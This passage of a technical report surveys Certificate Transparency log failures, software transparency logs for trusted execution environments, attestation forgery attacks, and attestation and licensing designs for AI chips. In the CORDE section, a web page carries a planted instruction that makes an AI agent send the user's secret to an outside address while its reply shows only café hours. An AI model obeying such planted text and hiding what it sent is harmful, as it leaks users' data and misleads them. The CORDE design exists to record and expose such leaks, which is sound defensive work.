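The later work by Sun and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it identifies particular faults. They built a program called a watcher, which queries several monitors for the same domain's certificates, combines the results and looks for certificates that only some monitors returned. It then helps an analyst find features that the missing certificates have in common. In a 52-day trial in early 2020 and follow-up experiments, the watcher found 14 probable faults in six monitors.

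For example, Entrust's search service treated capital and small letters as different, so a search for www.facebook.com would have missed a certificate issued for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". Browsers ignore capitals in domain names, so an attacker who tricked an authority into issuing that certificate could have used it against Facebook's visitors. The trial is several years old, and Sun and colleagues told the operators about the faults, so the results show the kinds of error that occur but may not reflect the state of any monitor today.

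Speed has been less of a problem. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) measured how soon the search service Censys picked up precertificates in the 11 busiest logs. Two of Cloudflare's logs lagged considerably, but the typical delay for every log was well within the time the log is allowed for publishing an entry.

Small monitors may be dropping out. In Filippo Valsorda's thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026), the operator of one monitor wrote that he was still working through logs from 2025 and would probably give up on them because he lacked the resources. Valsorda, who designed a newer type of log, considers it a severe problem when a monitor is more than a few hours behind.

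### One log, two histories

A dishonest log can deceive even careful readers by showing them different versions of its history, which is called a split view. Suppose an attacker controls both a certificate authority and a log with 1,000 entries. The attacker uses the authority to sign a false certificate for a bank, then builds two trees for the log. Entry 1,001 is the false certificate in the first tree and a harmless one in the second. Anyone checking on behalf of the victims gets the first tree, with a valid proof that it contains the false certificate. The bank's monitor gets the second tree, so it does not see the false certificate.

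Both trees extend the same 1,000 entries, so each reader's consistency proof succeeds. The operator must then keep the two groups of readers apart permanently, because no consistency proof can connect the two trees. Two signed tree heads for 1,001 entries with different root hashes would prove the fraud, but the bank and the victims' side each have only one of them.

The operator can also cheat more simply by signing an SCT for the false certificate and never adding it to any tree. Treitz found no major browser that does its own inclusion checks, for reasons of privacy and efficiency.

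Chrome's rule about different operators makes either trick harder. The bank's monitor reads all the accepted logs, so it finds the false certificate if at least one of the logs that signed an SCT is honest. The attacker therefore needs the help or stolen keys of at least two log operators as well as an authority.

There is some evidence that logs have published the certificates they promised to. A log makes this promise by issuing a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), and by June 2023 Cert Spotter, which checks whether logs keep these promises, had never found an SCT for a certificate that the log left out. But Cert Spotter gets the certificates it checks from the logs, so if every log that issued an SCT for a certificate hid that certificate, Cert Spotter would never see it or its SCTs.

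Treitz used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to examine the problem. Hashes and signatures in the model are unbreakable, so attacks arise only when somebody misbehaves. To meet the standard, the evidence must identify everyone responsible and nobody innocent whenever a browser accepts a false certificate. Ordinary Certificate Transparency meets this standard if the logs are honest and an honest monitor does its job. When the logs could be dishonest, Tamarin found an attack in which a log hides the false certificate's entry from the monitor, which then has no grounds to blame either the authority or the log.

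### Auditing, comparison and witnesses

Chrome has tried to close this gap since March 2021 with SCT auditing. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates and SCTs their browsers receive, and Google checks that the logs contain the certificates. Because the SCTs come from users' browsers, a log operator cannot hide having issued them. In Treitz's model, auditing removes the need to trust the logs, but only for users who take part. Those users also give up some privacy, since the certificates reveal sites they have visited.

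Random sampling works well against mass interception but poorly against attacks on a few people. If each victim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the false certificate, an attack on 300,000 people, roughly the scale of the DigiNotar interception, would produce about 30 reports, but an attack on 100 people would have a 99% chance of producing none. Treitz found no comparable audits in Firefox or Safari.

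Before April 2022, Chrome had a blunter safeguard that required at least one of a certificate's SCTs to come from a log run by Google. This let Google see every certificate that Chrome accepted. Hardenize, a security company, explains that auditing made this rule unnecessary, and that Google's logs then stopped being a single point of failure, at least in theory.

Another defense, called gossip, is for readers to compare the tree heads they receive. If the bank's monitor and the victims' auditor exchange their heads for 1,001 entries, they have proof of the split view. Treitz concludes that gossip, unlike auditing, cannot remove the need for honest logs. For example, it cannot expose a log that leaves a certificate out of its only tree, because every reader sees the same incomplete history.

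This comparison rarely happens. Google publishes a feed of tree heads, but in Valsorda's thread Ayer called it too unreliable for monitors to depend on. When a log in that case stopped signing new tree heads, no monitor operator complained. Ayer guessed that no monitor still checked whether tree heads were recent.

Browser makers forbid split views. Apple does not accept logs that present conflicting trees, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires logs to be consistent from every point of view. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program Google runs to test all accepted logs for availability, inclusion and consistency. However, a dishonest log that recognized Google's machines could show them an honest tree and show other users a different one.

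Witnesses are independent parties that compare a log's tree heads before anyone relies on them. The log sends a witness its new head, with a consistency proof from the last head that the witness signed. The witness signs the new head if the proof is valid, and refuses to sign any head that conflicts with one it has already signed. Readers accept only heads that enough witnesses have signed, so the log's operator would have to corrupt the witnesses too in order to show readers a false history.

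Chrome's policy requires a certain number of SCTs but no witness signatures. Witnesses sign tree heads, which browsers do not check. Their signatures would help monitors and auditors detect a split view, but would not stop a browser from accepting an SCT for a certificate that the log never added. To prevent that, the browser would need to check a witnessed tree head and an inclusion proof along with the certificate.

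### How logs have failed

Documented failures have mostly been accidents. Google Chrome's guide to the life of a log says that Google cannot tell accidental violations from deliberate ones, so it treats serious cases as deliberate and retires the log. Chrome then ignores any signed certificate timestamp (SCT) from that log dated after a cutoff. A certificate with an earlier SCT from the retired log keeps working if it also has one from a log that is still active. If all the logs behind a certificate failed, its owner would have to replace it. Google also requires operators to divide new logs by certificate expiry date, so a failure affects only certificates that expire in one period, such as the second half of 2025.

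*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single wrong bit made DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log unusable in the summer of 2021. The error, probably caused by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, was in the hash of one certificate, and the log had already signed tree heads that depended on the wrong hash. DigiCert couldn't feasibly find other data that matched the wrong hash, and correcting it would have meant changing a tree that the log had already signed, which is the kind of tampering that logs exist to expose. The error had no effect on web users.

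In March 2022, Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in its log Oak 2022. *Oak 2022* (2022) records that it recovered the correct data from Google's copy of the log. Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti 2022-2 and Yeti 2023 logs in October 2022 after unrecoverable database failures, as DeBlasio announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (2022). It retired Yeti 2025 in July 2025 after what Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, called unrecoverable errors. Certificates in these logs also needed SCTs from other logs to work in browsers, so they remained public in those other logs.

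Missed deadlines are a more direct breach, because an SCT is a log's promise to publish a certificate within a set time, normally 24 hours. Aas writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) that important logs have exceeded their limit several times. A false certificate could then have stayed hidden in a late log for longer than the rules allow, though a monitor would still have found it on time if another log had published it by the deadline.

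The theft of a log's key would be even more serious, because the thief could sign SCTs for certificates that the log never receives. In May 2020, DigiCert (2020) shut down its CT2 log because attackers might have reached the signing key through flaws in Salt, a tool for managing servers. DigiCert did not believe anyone had misused the key, but it told certificate authorities to replace every SCT the log had issued since the evening of May 2. An attacker with the key would also have needed an SCT from one of Google's logs to satisfy Chrome, and getting one would have made the certificate public.

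A cutoff date alone would not stop someone who stole a log's key, because the thief could backdate a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). Chrome protects against this by requiring another SCT from an active log. The thief could also use the stolen key to make a new certificate from a phased-out authority, such as Entrust, look old enough for Chrome to accept.

Some operators have shut logs down too early. DigiCert turned off its CT1 log on January 4, 2022, while Chrome still accepted it. *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2022) reports that DigiCert had given notice in a discussion group that normally dealt with technical questions. On January 10, Google announced that Chrome would retire the log in two weeks.

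The same thing happened to Tuscolo2025h2, a log that Valsorda helps to run, on January 19, 2026. It contained no unexpired certificates, so nobody lost protection, and a downloadable copy remained available. But Ayer pointed out that monitors would raise alarms about a missing log and operators who see too many false alarms start to ignore them. Valsorda restored read access within hours. Google admitted it had communicated its expectations badly and said it would automate the retirement of logs whose certificates have all expired.

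A log that stays online can still be too slow to read. In May 2026, DigiCert announced that it would shut down several expired logs nine days later. In the discussion under Roos's notice *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* (2026), Valsorda calculated that copying one of them would take about 4 million requests, or a month and a half at one request per second. DigiCert postponed closing the logs in question and raised its request limits, and Valsorda finished copying them within a few days.

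None of these accounts describes a false certificate that browsers accepted even though it appeared in no log. The system tolerated the corrupted entries, broken databases and closures because certificates needed several SCTs. Individual logs did breach their timing guarantee when they missed deadlines, and anyone who had obtained the CT2 key could have bypassed publication in that log.

Other gaps come from the browser itself. Chrome stops enforcing the logging rule if it has not received a new list of logs for 70 days, and it then accepts certificates with no SCTs at all. Without this exception, an outdated browser would reject good certificates from logs missing from its list, and new logs could never safely enter service. Google Chrome's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* reports severe breakage in other companies' applications that had copied the list. An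 AI chip that accepted only logged licenses and went a long time without updates would likewise have to either reject new logs or stop checking.

The requirement for several logs also makes certificate authorities dependent on them, because an authority that cannot obtain enough SCTs cannot issue a certificate that browsers will accept. Ristić (2025) calls this bottleneck terrifying in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, although it had caused no worldwide outage by then. Five organizations, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo, held most of the world's logged certificates, and many logs contained more than 2 billion each. The number of certificates will at least double as their maximum lifetime falls to 47 days by March 2029.

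### Costs and the static format

Older logs follow RFC 6962, the original specification, and keep their entries in a database that answers each reader's request separately. Aas, who heads the organization behind Let's Encrypt, wrote that cloud services for its RFC 6962 logs cost nearly seven figures a year. A log covering six months took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and readers who tried to download all of it sometimes overloaded the database. Limiting requests prevented this but slowed detection of misissued certificates. One test log failed when its database reached its 16-tebibyte limit.

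In 2023, Valsorda proposed a different format, the static log, which publishes its tree as ordinary files, each containing up to 256 certificates or hashes. Finished files never change, so any web cache can store and serve them. The usual software for these logs returns an SCT only after adding the certificate to the tree. Authorities wait slightly longer for the SCT, but it is no longer a promise that the log might fail to keep. This restores the order in Laurie and Langley's 2011 plan, in which publication came before evidence.

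| | RFC 6962 log | Static log |
|---|---|---|
| How readers get entries | The log answers each query from a database | Readers download fixed files, often from a cache |
| Longest delay before publication | Usually 24 hours | One minute under Chrome's policy |
| How to get an inclusion proof | The log looks up the certificate's hash | The reader takes the position from the SCT and builds the proof from files |
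| Reported annual cost | Nearly seven figures for Let's Encrypt's logs | About $10,000 for Tuscolo |

The two cost figures describe different workloads, and the lower one comes from the designer of the new format. MerkleMap, a company that runs a monitor, disputes the higher one. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage at Amazon's list price costs $27,600 a year, and that even a generous setup should not exceed $200,000. The company says it keeps more than 18 billion certificates in a single database for far less than Let's Encrypt pays. It also objects that Amazon, whose storage service suits the new format, is a major sponsor of Let's Encrypt.

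MerkleMap's arithmetic shows that storage alone cannot explain the bill. But Aas also mentions large, fast machines to handle readers' requests, and a public log, unlike a monitor's private database, has to serve anyone who asks. Let's Encrypt's post does not itemize the costs, so outsiders cannot settle the argument.

The technical objections have some merit. A reader who has only a certificate's hash can use it to request an inclusion proof from an older log, but not from a static one. Aas answers that the SCT now includes the certificate's position in the log, which is enough to find the proof. This works for auditors, who have the SCT, but not for someone without it.

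MerkleMap also criticizes Sunlight, a widely used program for static logs, for accepting any 32 bytes as the secret from which it derives the log's key. If a disk error replaced those bytes with zeros, the log would keep running with a key that anyone could compute. According to MerkleMap, Sunlight's author replied that this was not a vulnerability. The company also objects that Google used Chrome's market position to promote the format, which it says a standards body should have reviewed.

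MerkleMap has refused to read static logs, so its customers could miss some certificates. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, warned of this risk for monitors that don't support the new format. To limit it, Chrome at first accepted SCTs from static logs only if the certificate also had one from an RFC 6962 log. This condition also guarded against several new logs failing at once.

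In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in November 2025 that Chrome stop requiring certificates to use at least one log in the older format, since three operators already had static logs in Chrome and many large monitors could read them. Certificate authorities would have to wait until at least mid-March 2026 before relying on static logs alone, so that older copies of Chrome had time to update. Chrome's current policy no longer contains the requirement, so a certificate can be fully compliant and still be invisible to a monitor that reads only the older format.

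Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its RFC 6962 logs at the end of November 2025 and scheduled them to close on February 28, 2026. By September, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* (2026) listed only static logs, Sycamore and Willow, in production. Lower costs have also attracted smaller operators, such as Geomys, which is affiliated with Valsorda, and IPng Networks. Each additional independent operator makes the authorities less dependent on the big five.

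### Chrome's logging rules of 2026

For years, an authority could issue a website certificate without logging it and still comply with Chrome's rules, even though Chrome would reject the certificate. Until June 1, 2026, for example, DigiCert let customers opt out of logging to keep internal domain names private.

Two weeks later, on June 15, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) began requiring authorities in Chrome's root store to have every website precertificate in at least one recognized log before issuing the certificate itself. Previously, Google had only recommended logging within 24 hours. It still only recommends logging the final certificate, because the precertificate already contains the same names and key. An authority that issues a certificate without first logging its precertificate violates the policy and must report the incident publicly, even if the certificate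 never reaches a browser.

Browsers still require SCTs from at least two logs, so a certificate can satisfy the new rule for authorities but fail in Chrome. In May 2026, Chrome also stopped counting SCTs that websites delivered inside OCSP responses. Far fewer than one in 10 million connections used this option, according to *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026).

The June rule extends logging to certificates for software that never checks SCTs, such as the programs that made the Fina case dangerous. An honest authority will follow the rule, and any unlogged certificate found is now evidence of a violation. But an intruder who controls an authority's signing servers can issue certificates without logging them, and software that doesn't check SCTs will accept them. The rule also applies only to authorities in Chrome's root store, so it would not have covered Fina. Cloudflare recommended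 that the root stores that did include Fina consider requiring all their authorities to log certificates.

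## Public logs for software, firmware and attested hardware, 2018 to 2026

A chip's attestation report can show that the software's hash matches a known-good value, but not that the program is trustworthy or that other customers are getting the same one. Certificate Transparency fills a similar gap for websites, so researchers and companies have adapted public logs to software, firmware and, most recently, the machines themselves.

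### What a matching hash leaves open

Most of these systems use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and some NVIDIA chips have a similar mode. Attestation lets a customer check which program is running in a TEE before sending it private data.

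But attestation cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the software when the hardware computed the hash, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out.

In principle, a customer could read the source code, compile it and compare the result with the attested hash. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft, explains why hardly anyone can do this. Compiling the same code twice does not always produce identical files. Serious flaws also survive expert review for years. Cloud services often change weekly, and some of those changes are urgent security fixes that providers cannot delay until every customer has reviewed the code.

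They also describe an attack that attestation alone would not detect. A company runs an AI chat service in a TEE and, perhaps under government pressure, sends one user's requests to a variant that copies the conversation to a third party. The variant runs on genuine hardware, and the company has signed it as a security update. The user gets normal answers and a valid attestation report, much as most browsers in Iran showed a normal secure page during the DigiNotar attack. If the user's software refused any program missing from a public log, the company would have to publish the variant's hash where an auditor could find it.

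### Logging software and firmware

In 2023, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues cited earlier logs for software packages and firmware updates, including a 2018 design. Sigsum, a deliberately minimal design, records little more than signed checksums (hashes of files). This protects the log from spam and makes checking feasible on simple devices. However, a checksum only identifies a file, so anyone who wants to know what a logged program does has to get a copy elsewhere.

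Under the 2024 framework, a component benefits from publication only if reviewers can inspect it, they can sign a statement about the version they inspected, and attestation can show that the running copy is that version. Without attestation, a published review may cover software the machine isn't running.

Companies had met these conditions unevenly. Intel published the source code of its TDX module, which manages TEEs on its server processors, with extensive documentation and a way to reproduce the exact file. AMD published firmware for its equivalent without even basic documentation. Amazon released an audit of its Nitro system, but the audit gave no technical guarantee that the audited design was the one in use.

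Hardware is even harder to verify, because nobody has a scalable way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Auditing the supply chain or inspecting random samples helps but gives much less certainty than recompiling a program. The framework therefore covers only software and assumes that the hardware is correct.

The framework proposes three levels of transparency, with review by the company's own staff, by outside parties with special access, or by the public. In a study of more than 800 non-experts, people were more comfortable sharing data at the higher levels. Some participants misunderstood what transparency meant, but adding a minute of explanation to the introductory video at least halved the rate of these misconceptions. The study measured comfort, which is a poor guide to safety. The framework also lists serious flaws found in open-source software.

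### A log that checks what it records

The Code Transparency Service, which Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues described in 2023, applies logging to the whole process of producing cloud software. An update would go through it as follows:

1. The developer signs a statement containing the new program's hash and sends it to the log.
2. The log checks the statement against its rules, records it and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed root hash and an inclusion proof.
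3. The developer gives the program, statement and receipt to a cloud provider, which starts the program in a TEE.
4. The customer's software compares the attested hash with the one in the statement and checks the receipt. If anything is missing or does not match, it sends no data.

Unlike an SCT, the receipt proves that the log has already recorded the statement, and the customer can still check the receipt without contacting the log.

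This log can apply stricter rules than a certificate log does. For example, it could require a new release to come from a project's main branch and carry an authorized manager's signature. It could also require the program to be compiled inside a TEE, which would sign a record of the build. Such rules can stop some attacks before the software reaches anyone. The log's own code must then perform more checks correctly, so the design also records that code and the rules in the log so that an auditor can replay past decisions.

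An old program with a known flaw stays in the log permanently, and a dishonest cloud provider could keep using it with a valid receipt. The researchers suggest making statements expire, or having the log issue fresh receipts that confirm a version is still the latest. If the provider fetched a new receipt every day, a customer would be at most a day out of date.

The researchers expect a small number of organizations to do the expensive audits for everyone, as certificate monitors do for website owners, so customers would not have to read the log themselves. The cloud provider could obstruct these audits by cutting off access to the log, so other organizations should keep copies.

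Some hardware can check only an ordinary signature when it starts. For these devices, the researchers suggest a separate signing service that checks the receipt before signing the firmware. This makes logging possible for simple chips, but they must rely on the service to check the receipt, and anyone who steals its key can get them to accept unlogged firmware.

The 2023 prototype could record 1,550 statements a second. The researchers used it to log builds of open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and Triton, a program for serving AI models. They acknowledge that the approach "does not quite solve the problem" of whether code is trustworthy, but it gives auditors a signed record of who approved the code.

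### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a public software log in Private Cloud Compute, a consumer service that handles AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's own servers. A device sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in the log, so the device enforces logging, as a browser does for certificates.

According to the 2024 framework, Apple has published the source code of some important components, including those for attestation and logging. It also provides a Virtual Research Environment where outsiders can start the server software and examine its behavior. To guard against altered hardware, Apple takes high-resolution images of components during manufacturing and audits servers in its data centers under third-party oversight.

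Apple's hardware checks still depend heavily on Apple. In *Mind the Gap*, a short 2026 paper, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call this approach vertical integration, since one company controls manufacturing, setup and operation, and note that it does not allow independent verification. Apple also supplies both the servers and the devices that check them, so users have to trust Apple's code on their devices to do the check correctly.

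### How an attested log can still mislead

Certificate logs need witnesses, or readers who compare what the log shows them, to expose a split view. Shiina and colleagues explained in November 2026 that running a log inside a TEE does not remove this need, even though the operator cannot alter the code that keeps the history. An operator can start two copies of the same log program, and both will pass attestation because both run the expected code. A service can then write its records to one copy while the operator shows customers the other, which has a consistent history but lacks the records the operator wants to hide.

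CORDE is designed for AI agents that run in trusted execution environments. These agents often have to send out messages, such as web searches, that may contain private information. CORDE holds each message back until a log has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it. In one demonstration, a user asked for a café's opening hours, and a malicious instruction on the web page made the agent send the user's secret to an outside address. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the log contained the message with the secret.

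CORDE prevents the trick with two logs by tying the AI service to one log's key:

1. When the log service starts, it generates a key pair inside its TEE. A second copy of the service would have a different key.
2. Each copy of the AI service accepts a single log key, which stays fixed while it runs, and sends records only to the log that holds the matching private key.
3. Before sending any data, the user's software verifies the AI service's attestation and asks which log key it uses.
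4. When the user later reads the records, the software checks that they come from the log with that same key.

The log numbers each user's records in order. When a user requests them, the log signs the latest number together with a random value the user has just supplied, so the user can tell that the answer is new and that no record is missing. Saved conversations need extra protection because another copy of the AI service could open them while the user is offline. The log therefore keeps their decryption key and releases it only to copies of the service tied to the same log.

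This works without witnesses because each user reads only the records about their own data. A public log whose monitors look for bad entries for other people would also have to ensure that everyone had the same log key.

Users still need the correct hashes for both programs and a reason to trust the code. Shiina and colleagues' design does not provide either, but they suggest publishing the hashes in a separate transparency log, as Apple does. If too many of the machines running CORDE's log crash, the log's key is lost. A replacement log starts with a new key, and users who ask for their old records get an error.

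On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify, CORDE increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. The test covered 723 tasks on an NVIDIA H100. An average task made about 18.5 calls to outside tools, and recording each one took about 43 milliseconds. The AI model accounted for nearly all the remaining time, so the percentage increase would be larger with a faster model. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a record in the log.

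The table compares the three systems that log software or its behavior.

| System | What the log records | Who enforces logging | Who reads the log | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Transparency Service | Signed statements about code, builds and rules | The customer's software, which requires a receipt | Mainly a few specialist auditors | Prototype in 2023 |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The software that runs on the servers | Apple's devices | Outside researchers | In production |
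| CORDE | Each message that leaves the AI service | The AI service's attested code | Each user, for their own data | Prototype in 2026 |

### Valid reports from unsafe places

All three systems fail if someone can forge attestation reports. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that anyone who could open the server could do this cheaply. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, summarizes two such attacks. WireTap, disclosed on September 30, extracted a signing key from an Intel server in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. TEE.fail, disclosed four weeks later, did the same to newer Intel servers in about 15 minutes.

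The attacker inserts a device between the processor and its memory and works out the key from the encrypted traffic. With a stolen key, the TEE.fail researchers forged a report full of nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest trust level. Intel and AMD say their products do not protect against this kind of physical attack, and an update to the processor's internal code cannot fix the weakness.

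A software log does not protect against a forged attestation report, because the forger can put any logged hash in it. Evidence that the chip is in a building where attackers cannot open the server would help, but ordinary attestation reports do not include it. Ritual's developer points out that anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it on a suitable machine in a basement and get a report that looked exactly like one from a Google data center.

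### Evidence from two parties

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds evidence from the data center operator to the chip maker's evidence. Most of the protocol's designers work at Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company that runs services in TEEs.

The second source of evidence is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in the server that records hashes of the software loaded at startup and signs reports about them. The operator certifies the TPM's key, which shows that the TPM belongs to its data center.

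Checking the two reports separately is not enough. An attacker could run the program on a machine in a basement and forward all questions for the TPM to a properly run cloud server. The verifier would receive a genuine report from each machine and could mistake them for reports from one. The designers call this a mix-and-match attack. On a server rented without any of the operator's own software, their protocol prevents it in four steps:

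1. As the server starts, the processor measures the main system software and records the results in the TPM.
2. The system creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved configuration.
3. The program in the TEE puts a hash of the matching public key in its own attestation report, which the chip maker's keys authenticate.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number and gets both reports back. It checks the signatures and certificates, confirms that the hash in one report matches the key that signed the other, and compares the startup measurements that both contain.

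Two servers with identical software produce identical measurements, so matching measurements alone would not show which server produced them. The operator's certificate and the processor's hardware identity tie the evidence to a particular server.

The guarantee is weaker on an ordinary cloud server, because the operator controls both each customer's virtual TPM and the certificate behind it. The designers argue that a big cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That argument is reasonable when the operator is neutral. But in AI chip verification, the operator may be the party under suspicion, and its claims about a chip's location would then be much less trustworthy.

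The designers' mathematical proof of security assumes an attacker who controls all the host software but cannot forge the hardware's signatures. It therefore does not cover an attacker who has stolen an Intel key by an attack such as TEE.fail and can write any hash into a forged report. A list of the operator's processors should help in that case, because the forged report still identifies the processor whose key the attacker stole.

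The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel processors. Other operators would have to give customers access to the TPM. Flashbots' article *Mind the Gap* warns that some may be reluctant to do so because it adds work and could expose internal details.

Several customers' virtual machines can also share one virtual TPM key, which makes it harder to notice when somebody copies an identity. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public registry modeled on Certificate Transparency that would record each new key, its issuer and the time. Verifiers could then look for duplicates.

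### Lists of vetted machines

Simpler systems only record which processors belong to which operator. Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that a particular processor identity is in its inventory. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so the old endorsement no longer applies. According to Ritual's developer, Intel had not yet released the necessary tools.

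Flashbots reports that anyone can send a processor's hardware identity to Google's "confidential host registry" and learn whether the processor belongs to Google. Flashbots has added this check to its own verification software. Google decides which entries to include and answers the queries. Flashbots mentions no append-only history of the registry, so a user has to trust the answer Google gives at the time.

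The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a group of organizations, many of them blockchain projects, that wants to vouch for machines without relying on the operator's signature. Some of its founding companies need this assurance for their own networks. The alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website* describes a signed registry of server hardware identities and lists Secret Network and Phala Network as members.

Members decide which machines to admit. According to zkVerify (2025), which joined later, members visit sites and audit machines, several members check and sign every entry, and no member can approve or change an entry alone. At the first ceremony, held during the Devconnect conference, members vetted five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They sent the machines random challenges, checked their attestation reports and compared hashes of the results.

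Human witnesses are the first of three planned levels. The second would add the protocol of Rezabek and colleagues, and the third would monitor machines continuously. Ritual's developer reports that only the first level is in operation and that checking every processor in person won't scale.

Members also have an interest in the outcome. Phala, for example, sells computing on servers at OVH, and its co-founders took part in the ceremony. Requiring several signatures limits what one company can do, but it protects less when all the signers benefit from a longer list.

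A user can check a machine through the alliance's server. According to Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the server verifies the attestation report, extracts the processor's identity and looks it up on a list of approved machines. If the machine is listed, the server returns a signed token containing a label for the machine. A single key signs the token in the standard mode, while an optional mode combines partial signatures. The token shows that the processor is on the list, but not who inspected it or when.

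Accounts differ on whether outsiders can see the registry. Phala (2025) said in October that anyone could confirm the location and certification of every machine in its cloud, and zkVerify said in December that anyone could inspect the alliance's registry. Ritual's developer later found that the append-only log described in the alliance's charter had no public interface for queries. The developer's account is more credible because it is more specific and comes from a customer who recommends Phala's service. Outsiders therefore cannot yet monitor the registry as they monitor certificate logs, and users have to rely on the alliance's members.

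Even a fully public registry would be harder to monitor than a certificate log. Google could recognize a false certificate for its own domain by reading the log entry, but an entry that places a processor in a building looks the same whether or not it is true. To check it, somebody has to visit the building or have reliable records from it.

An entry can also become false after an honest inspection. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest operator that removes an endorsed machine from its data center without resetting it. Under Intel's scheme, the machine would keep producing acceptable evidence from its new location until the endorsement expired or the operator corrected its inventory.

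## How verifiers of AI chips could fail: license and attestation designs, 2024 to 2026

NVIDIA's H100, a data-center AI chip, can already sign reports about its identity and firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a signed permission, exists only in published designs. Both depend on a few signing keys, as web certificates do, so both could fail in ways similar to the certificate authorities DigiNotar and Symantec.

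### From a fused key to NVIDIA's root

When NVIDIA makes an H100, it burns a unique private key into fuses on the chip, where nobody can change it. Gu and colleagues, who studied the system on a server with eight of these chips, describe five certificates that connect the chip to NVIDIA:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public key for checking the chip's reports. The chip derives the matching private key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware.
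2. The device identity certificate identifies the individual chip. The fused key that belongs to it signs the attestation certificate.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs device identity certificates.
4. The model certificate links the provisioner to the root.
5. The root certificate is NVIDIA's own, and NVIDIA signs it with the root's own key.

The chip verifier in this system is a program that runs in the customer's protected virtual machine. It gets the first two certificates from the chip and the other three from NVIDIA's driver. It then replaces the driver's root certificate with a copy it already has, because anyone who tampered with the driver could supply a false root. After checking the signatures, it queries NVIDIA's OCSP service to confirm that the certificates are still valid.

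Next, the verifier requests the report, which identifies the driver and firmware versions and contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of known-good hashes for those versions. The lists have their own certificate chain, which ends in a second root that the verifier also stores locally. If any hash in the report differs from the allowed values, the chip fails the check.

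A chip that passes attestation is a genuine NVIDIA product with firmware that NVIDIA has approved, but a regulator still would not know what its owner is computing. Attestation can support a claim but cannot force anyone to follow a rule, because even an owner whose software kept a signed record of its work could run something else on the same hardware without a record.

Outsiders also have few ways to check NVIDIA's work. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the system by intercepting traffic between its parts. They found that a server's operator could still read 1,042 control fields on the chip when the protected mode was on, and no public documentation explains what each field does.

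### Licenses in firmware and in circuits

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out a simple form of offline licensing that a chipmaker could add to existing chips. A regulator signs a small file containing a chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip handles the license as follows:

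1. When it starts up or exhausts its allowance, it looks for a license with its own ID and a higher number than any it has used.
2. It checks the regulator's signature with a public key stored in the firmware.
3. It records the license number in permanent memory, so that nobody can use the license again.
4. It counts down the allowance as it works and stops at zero unless it finds another license.

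Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of permanent memory, which limits how many licenses a chip can use in its lifetime. Each license might then have to last longer, so the regulator would have to wait longer for a chip to stop. Petrie suggests that a chip with no suitable memory generate a request containing random data, which its owner would send to the regulator for signing.

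Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, makes this exchange the main method and moves it into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" each control an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. A block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner sends it to the license issuer, which signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and then increases its allowance, which falls with every operation and returns to zero when the power goes off. An old license cannot be reused because the next request contains a different number.

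Repeating the blocks is meant to defeat physical tampering. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the logic around them. 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area. But if all the blocks accept the same issuer's key, a thief who copies that key can unlock them all without touching the chip. Petrie therefore suggests mixing in blocks that use other algorithms, or secrets that the issuer shares with each block in advance.

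### A break-in at the issuer

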